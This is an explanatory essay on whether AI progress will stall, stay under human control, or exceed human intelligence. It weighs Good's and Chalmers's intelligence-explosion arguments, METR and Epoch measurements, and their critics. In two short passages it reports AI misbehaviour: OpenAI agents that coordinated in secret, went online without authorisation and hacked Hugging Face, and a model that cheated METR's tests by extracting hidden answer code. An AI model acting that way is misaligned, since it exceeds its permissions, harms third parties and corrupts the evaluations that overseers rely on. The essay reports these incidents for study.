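# Whether AI will stop improving or stay subject to human preferences, and the case that it will outstrip human intelligence

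## What the dispute is about, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for several years, and people who follow it disagree about what comes next. Some expect the improvement to level off, and some think governments or companies could halt it. Others expect it to continue for as long as anyone will pay for it, with the systems remaining tools that do what people want. An older idea challenges all of these views. It is that a machine that can do AI research can help build a better machine, which does the research better still, and that repeating this process could produce machines that pass human intelligence quickly and in ways nobody can foresee.

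*Superintelligence* means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones, though writers differ on how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper has 22 authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems. The idea is therefore no longer fringe, although some of the people who take it seriously also have a financial stake in it.

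### Four questions

Arguments about all this tend to slide between four questions:

1. Will progress stop by itself, because ideas, data or chips run short?
2. Could people stop it, if they decided to?
3. Could it continue while the systems stay subordinate to what people want?
4. If none of these holds, how fast would it go, and could anyone predict its course?

A levelling off in AI progress would not settle whether people can control AI. In July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) were working on security tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened without an intelligence explosion, and systems of the same ability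 would remain in use during a plateau.

Suppose a company's systems do five years' worth of research in six months, but all work halts after each new model until a human team has tested it and chosen the next goal. This is an intelligence explosion by the definition above, and people are still steering it, though this example doesn't show that anyone could keep up such a routine. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to leave less time for steering, so the two answers affect each other in practice, even though neither implies the other.

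The power to stop AI development is also separate from the decision to stop it. A government that could switch off every large data centre in its territory might prefer not to. If it did switch them off, nobody would learn whether progress had been about to run out anyway.

How fast a process moves does not determine how predictable it is. Bacteria in a warm dish can double every twenty minutes, yet a biologist can predict fairly well how many there will be in a few hours. A geological fault creeps only a few centimetres a year, but nobody can predict the date of the earthquake.

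"Subordinate to what people want" also covers two things. *Alignment* means making a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. *Corrigibility* is a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. A system with excellent aims that resisted every attempt to change them would be aligned but not corrigible. That resistance would be a problem if the people testing its aims had made a mistake.

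### How companies build a frontier AI system

A *frontier* system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given date. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Nearly everything the system can do depends on how training sets them.

The first long stage is *pretraining*, in which engineers feed the network an enormous amount of text. At each point, the network gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text (a *token*), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, the procedure lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. This quantity is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. After trillions of these adjustments, the network has learned grammar,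 facts and programming languages, because they all help it predict the next token.

After pretraining, a network can continue text but can't reliably perform tasks. For that, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which the system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the steps behind high scores more probable. A program can check millions of answers to coding and mathematics problems without human involvement, and those are the fields where the method has brought large gains. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For matters like tone or refusing dangerous requests, the scores come from human ratings or other models.

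Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they don't write the system's aims into it line by line, so they have to test it afterwards to find out what it learned. This matters for all the later discussion of control.

Developers also do not know in advance which changes to the recipe will help, so they run *experiments*. They try an idea on small models, compare the results and extrapolate to a size that is too expensive for trial and error. This can mislead because, as Chan and colleagues point out, small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. The full training run can take three months or more.

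All of this requires *compute*, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A network with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training, experiments and daily use share the same stock of chips, so a company that uses more chips for one has fewer for the others.

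Training AI models also requires data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers have responded by training on synthetic data, which models generate, and on problems whose answers a machine can check.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. If a better method reaches last year's level with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Gains in efficiency multiply gains in hardware, so four times the chips with three times the efficiency do the work of twelve times the chips. New hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone.

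Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of developing AI into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Anthropic reports that its Claude models now write most of its code and can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still fall well short at choosing the goals. AI performance on routine work also varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeed alone at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involve launching one.

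Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* lists people's remaining roles as selecting research goals, validating results and overseeing computing infrastructure. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that OpenAI's specialists credit humans with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check on Anthropic and concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a public summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That check is seriously limited because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according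 to the notice that opens METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Two yardsticks

Most claims about the pace of progress rest on one of two measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. A statistical model estimates each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so systems that took different tests can be placed on one scale. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

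Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. On mathematics alone, Astra scores a record 170, but on software engineering it trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. The frontier has probably moved since, because OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Epoch puts the trend at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts it at 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

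METR's *time horizon* is easier to picture and easier to misread. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

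*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and β a measure of how steeply success falls off. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. For a chance of 80% the task has to be shorter by a factor of 4^(1/β), so the headline figure depends heavily on how much reliability one demands. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon is about 4 hours, by the reading of the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

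The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long a system can work unattended. METR says this plainly, but Anthropic mistakenly writes that Mythos Preview could "work for" at least that long. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human in the comparison is more like a new hire than an expert who knows the project. A system succeeds about half the time on average at its horizon, but its results vary by task. On tasks of about two hours, roughly its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

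The trend is steep. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, then 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last value had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR can only bracket a system's ability if its collection includes tasks that the system fails, and it was running out of such tasks for the best systems. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that collection.

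Cheating has made the horizon even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but plausible, since a horizon of 12 hours in February,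 doubling every four months, would reach about 40 hours in September. Models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The two measures agree fairly well. Naam notes that each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a rise of about five points on the index, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both measures rely on tasks that a machine can grade. METR (2026) cautioned in January that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

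### Who holds which view

Anthropic thinks a stall is possible but unlikely. Naam does not predict a stall either, but he says that AI inside the laboratories reliably completes research tasks that take minutes rather than hours, and that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on the wrong charts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and US President Donald Trump disagreed. OpenAI says that AI can speed up AI research under human oversight, but that maintaining this oversight will require solving new technical and governance problems. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible, based on evidence they call preliminary. Sam Altman,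 OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk go further and say that "the singularity", the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, has already arrived. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it comes that fast it would probably kill everyone. He adds that people could stop the laboratories, the laboratories could choose to stop, or the estimates could be wrong.

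## Whether human intelligence is a ceiling for machines

Machines surpassed people at arithmetic long ago, and at chess in 1997. Whether they could surpass people at nearly everything is a separate question from whether they could improve themselves. Human engineers could do all the work, over two centuries, and still build a machine cleverer than any human.

### What holds brains back

There is no good reason to think that human brains are the best thinking machines physics allows. Natural selection kept whatever helped people's ancestors to have children, and a talent for proving theorems was at most a side effect. It also worked under limits that have little to do with thinking. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the body has to feed the brain, which makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Engineers face neither limit,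 and a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains running on roughly 20 watts each. Chips may well do less thinking per watt, but a company can make up for that by using more electricity.

Neurons are also slow. They fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. A chip's clock ticks billions of times a second, and optical fibre carries signals at about 200 million metres a second. This doesn't mean that an AI system thinks millions of times faster than a person, because a network with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion arithmetic operations for every token, and a brain does an enormous amount in parallel. METR found that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, which is a better guide to their present advantage.

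A current model can also work with hundreds of pages of text at once, whereas most people can hold only a handful of items in mind.

Copying probably matters most. It takes about 25 years to produce a research scientist, and each new one has to learn everything from the beginning. A developer can train a system once and then run as many copies as its chips allow, each with everything the first one learned. The copies also share the first one's blind spots, so a thousand of them are a weaker check on each other than a thousand people would be.

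### How many researchers fit on one company's chips

Chan and colleagues put a number on this advantage. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the size of the workforce:

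10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. A day's work could take ten times as many tokens, or a tenth as many, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million researchers.

The estimate assumes that somebody has already built a system as good as an expert researcher, which is a large part of what the dispute is about. It also assumes that this system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. That could easily be wrong, because one way to get better answers from a model is to let it reason for longer. If expert-level work took a hundred times as many tokens, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models on research, leaving none for its customers.

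Even 200,000 researchers would be a huge research staff, but their number doesn't measure their intelligence. Chan and colleagues concede that a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a related criticism of models in which more efficient AI simply means more AI workers. He writes that such models describe an explosion of labour but don't model the growth of intelligence itself.

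### Can a system trained on human text only match people?

Many people suspect, with some reason, that a system that learns from human writing can never do better than the humans who wrote it. Pretraining lowers the network's average prediction error, which is smallest when its probabilities match how often people write each continuation. A perfectly trained network would therefore write as people do, including their mistakes. If most writers get a fact wrong in the same way, the network scores best by predicting that mistake.

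Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies two very large primes and writes down the product, followed by the primes. To predict the primes, the network would have to factor the product, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Training probably wouldn't teach the network to do it either, so the example shows only that fully meeting the training target would take more than human ability.

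The stronger reply is that developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning. If a program scores the answers, no human needs to know the right one beforehand.

AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, is the classic case. It learned the board game Go from the rules alone, without any human games. For each position, its network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used those numbers to look ahead and find better moves than the network's first guesses. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's moves and the game's winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

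Silver's team also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught system did, but the self-taught system was beating it within a day of starting to train. That is close to a direct test of the imitation objection, and the objection failed for Go.

Go is close to an ideal case for this kind of learning, however, because its rules never change and a computer can play millions of games, each with a clear winner. Chan and colleagues say the key question about data is how widely such learning can be applied. They think AI research may suit it well, while fields such as biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

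### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is closer to Go than to biology in this respect, because a computer can check a proof. Once someone has rewritten an argument in a language called Lean, software checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down. According to the system's proof, it can. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Clay poses the problem in four versions and that the proof addresses the two that amount to a disproof, with a smooth force driving a fluid that starts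 at rest. It also reports that as many as 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. At Chan and colleagues' rate for converting tokens to researcher-days, that is 260,000 researcher-days, or about a thousand years of work for one person. It is also little more than 1% of the tokens they think OpenAI can generate in a day.

OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof, but according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nobody had independently verified the result when it came out and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) has a more confident headline but notes a controversy.

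The controversy bears on the imitation objection. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that the company denied all the allegations about where the proof came from. But according to The Pioneer, OpenAI also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The pair's result at that point concerned a different set of equations, so the system is unlikely to have copied a finished proof, though it may still have had human help that nobody can now measure.

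The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a much better test. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. A day later two organisations from the Lean community, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified both the statement and the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Certifying the statement matters because, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone still has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

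The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard has said that no human yet fully understands it. Clay's rules require publication in a journal and at least two years of scrutiny before Clay can consider a prize, according to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*.

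Alpöge and Buckmaster released another Navier–Stokes paper on the same day, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. This paper deserves less confidence. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had checked it, and the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released.

If no human had ever written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude cannot have copied one from human writing, so the strict form of the imitation objection is wrong. This doesn't show that Claude is a better mathematician than the best people. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood, although he says that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. A machine of ordinary professional ability might also prove things that no person ever has if it could do a thousand years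 of work in a week. For most practical purposes, it would hardly matter which explanation was right.

### The claim that learning to be human-like is intractable

A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists think they have a proof that machine learning cannot produce a human-like mind in any feasible amount of time. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer with perfect data and any learning method she likes, including methods nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she wants of a situation *s* together with something a human might do in it. Her task is to find a program *A*, below some maximum size, such that

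Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours humans might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance that a random guess is human-like. The engineer only has to beat random guessing by a small margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations get more complex, though not too fast. She doesn't have to succeed every time.

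The proof works by contradiction. It uses a puzzle in which a solver sees examples of inputs and outputs and is promised that either a small, fast program predicts the outputs perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that telling these cases apart is intractable, meaning that the work required becomes unmanageable as the inputs get longer. His result, like most of its kind, relies on the widely believed but unproven assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution. Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the perfect program would exist, and if repeated attempts failed, there would be none. The method would make an intractable puzzle easy, so no such method can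 exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's systems are at best "decoys", which look human only until someone tests them properly.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the argument is flawed because it requires a learning method to work on *any* data a fast program could generate, including the puzzle's deliberately difficult data. The engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured; human chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels for photographs", the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify ImageNet, a well-known collection of pictures on which neural networks succeeded years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

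One might defend the proof by arguing that people can carry out complicated algorithms, so their behaviour must contain some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people use pen and paper to carry out such algorithms. If the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier, and if the data omit them, the problem may no longer be a natural one. He adds that he hasn't proved that human-like AI is learnable.

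His reply seems to refute the proof as it stands. Even a repaired version would not settle whether human intelligence is a ceiling, because it would concern how closely a machine can resemble people. AlphaGo Zero played better than a version trained to imitate human players, even though it resembled them less.

### Is there a single scale to be ahead on?

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, objects to talk of machines passing human intelligence. In a 2017 essay, he argued that intelligence is not a quantity that can simply be increased. He wrote that every mind is specialised for a body and a surrounding world, and that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

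Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the intelligence explosion idea, published a reply the same year. The theorem counts every logically possible problem equally, and almost all of them are patternless noise. The real world is full of regularities, so a mind that is good at finding them has an advantage in a huge range of tasks. Guerzhoy's reply to the intractability proof also relies on the distinction between arbitrary problems and the ones people face.

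Chollet is right that intelligence has no natural unit, but a comparison doesn't always need one. If a machine beat the best human at every task, it would be ahead however the tasks were weighted. The weights matter when a machine does better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, as AI systems in 2026 do.

Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety. Even the superhuman systems the paper envisages might excel in some sciences but handle physical objects poorly.

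Whether a system with uneven abilities has "outstripped" people depends on why one is asking. Someone defending a hospital's network against a system that hacks better than any human has little reason to care that it is bad at manual work. An employer who wants to replace a whole job needs the system to manage every essential part of it, so its worst skill may matter more than its best. Chan and colleagues think that superhuman ability in narrow fields could arrive long before general superhuman ability, which would give society more time to respond.

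A superintelligent system would have to outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task, so a few spectacular wins fall far short. As of December 2026, no publicly known system meets this definition. But a machine wouldn't have to meet it to start building better machines, since it would only need to be good at AI research.

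## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, but not that they would build better machines.

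The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, added that step. Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one that matches a baby, and then, for slightly more money, one that matches the baby Newton. They teach this last machine how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science at that stage.

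Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that people still quote. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, if someone builds one, far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
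4. Since people designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine could do the same, and so could each of its successors.
6. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good wrote steps 1, 2, 3 and 6. Step 4 comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, and Ord points out that the repetition in step 5 is only implicit in Good's text. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before that condition.

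Good expected such a machine by 2000, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He thought the arrival of minds greater than ours would make the future unpredictable, and that ordinary technology, however fast it improved, would not amount to a singularity. Vinge's claim concerns what would follow if Good were right, and adds no support for Good's premises.

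### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument in its most careful form. He uses *AI* for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers also calls this superintelligence, though it is a much higher bar than the usual one. His premises are:

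1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. It could be a disaster, a shortage of energy, a lack of desire to continue, or somebody stopping them.

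The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an essay for the technology think tank IEET that this clause covered anything that might get in the way. But according to the paper, if AI+ turned out to be *unable* to design anything better than itself, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would be wrong.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more exactly also can't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is different, because developers can improve the learning method or train for longer. Today's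 frontier systems come from machine learning, so it would be surprising if one reached human level and its developers could get no further.

Only the third premise involves Good's loop of machines improving machines. It rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that whenever designers become more intelligent, their ability to design intelligent systems grows in proportion. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on it.

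The thesis doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers replaces it with any capacity *G*, such as programming ability, that meets two conditions. People must be able to create a system with more *G* than they have, by some factor δ greater than 1. And whenever one system has more *G* than another, the best system it can create must exceed the best the other can create by at least the same factor. Then, after *n* rounds,

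*G*ₙ ≥ δⁿ × *G*₀

where *G*₀ is the human level. If each system is 10% better than the last, 49 rounds are enough for a hundredfold gain. Whether anyone should care depends on what comes with *G*. A machine with a hundred times our programming ability might be no better than we are at making peace, although Chalmers suspects that enough other capacities would rise with it to make the explosion interesting.

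### Is designing machines a task for one mind?

Good's second premise can be disputed because his machine is only assumed to surpass every individual. Thousands of people work together to design a frontier AI system, using chips, software and published ideas from thousands more. A machine could be cleverer than any one of these people and still be worse at designing AI systems than all of them together.

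The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this point in a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which firms all over the economy make and borrow from each other, so a project that improves itself in isolation has to outdo everyone else combined. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who built tools to make his team better at building tools. Other people adopted and developed his ideas, and his laboratory never gained a large lead over the rest of the world.

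Chollet's 2017 essay reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of intelligence. According to the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that human intelligence is largely contained in civilisation and that our environment is currently the bottleneck. A better brain would then achieve little by itself. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems using things like technological artefacts. A person today has much the same brain as a person 5,000 years ago but can do far more.

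Chollet also mocked the idea that intelligence is a superpower that gives its holders an almost supernatural ability to shape their environment. Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this describes quite well how a human looks to a chimpanzee. We rely on civilisation for much of our thinking, but chimpanzees never built one, and a chimpanzee raised in ours doesn't become an engineer.

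A more practical reply is that machines can be copied cheaply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million expert-level AI researchers on its chips, if it had such a system. Within that one company, the copies could divide up the work and borrow each other's improvements, as Hanson's firms do. The objection, though strong against a single genius machine working alone, is therefore much weaker against a company with a large data centre.

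Such a company would still depend on others for chips, electricity and some of its data, which might hold it back. But Hanson's argument is mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. It is compatible with the whole economy speeding up together, and Hanson himself suggested in 2008 that machines able to do human work could make the world economy double in a week to a month.

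### Does a better designer produce a proportionally better design?

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observes that a relatively small gap in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average human, seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, has two good replies. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it gives no reason to expect the same returns after many rounds of improvement. Second, using the example this way confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. If the comparison is between design abilities, the gap between Turing and the average person does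 not seem small.

Thorstad's positive case is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AIs doing research would face it too.

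His example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Research productivity in the field fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept pace only by spending vastly more on research. This is solid evidence that ideas got harder to find, but much weaker evidence against a feedback loop. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If those chips had been able to do chip research, even a tiny fraction of that gain would have offset an eighteenfold rise in difficulty. They couldn't, and nobody knows how much research three million times the transistors would have produced. But ideas can get harder to find while a loop speeds up, as long as the capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty.

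Thorstad would answer that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The best chips now have about 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power but only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings.

That second finding depends heavily on the scale. Chess uses the Elo system, in which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a rating that rises linearly means odds that rise exponentially. Chalmers concedes more generally that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. The useful measure here is how much AI research a system can do, and chess ratings and transistor counts are both poor guides to that.

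Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to move the debate away from isolated examples. He proposed that each side write down a return-on-investment curve for thinking, showing how much thinking ability a system gains from a given amount of thinking about how to improve itself. Historical evidence could then count against some of the curves. The proposal doesn't establish which curve is right, but it turns "a better designer makes better designs", which is hard to deny, into a claim about amounts, which could be false.

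Present-day AI research doesn't settle the amounts either. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Dario Amodei's claim that human researchers at a single laboratory improve efficiency by something like 400% a year, and considers what ten times as many researchers might achieve. The figure might be 4,000% if the field is full of easy gains that nobody has had time to find, but 800%, or only 480%, if people have already found most of the practical ones.

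### Does the step repeat?

A series of improvements can go on forever and still produce only a small total gain. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the combined improvement never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but doubts they would set in so early. A 10% gain might lead to breakthroughs that bring more than 10% in the next round. He also considers that small improvements might lead to a dead end, where any further small change makes the design worse. He says a designer can avoid this by spotting a more promising, quite different design and switching directly to it.

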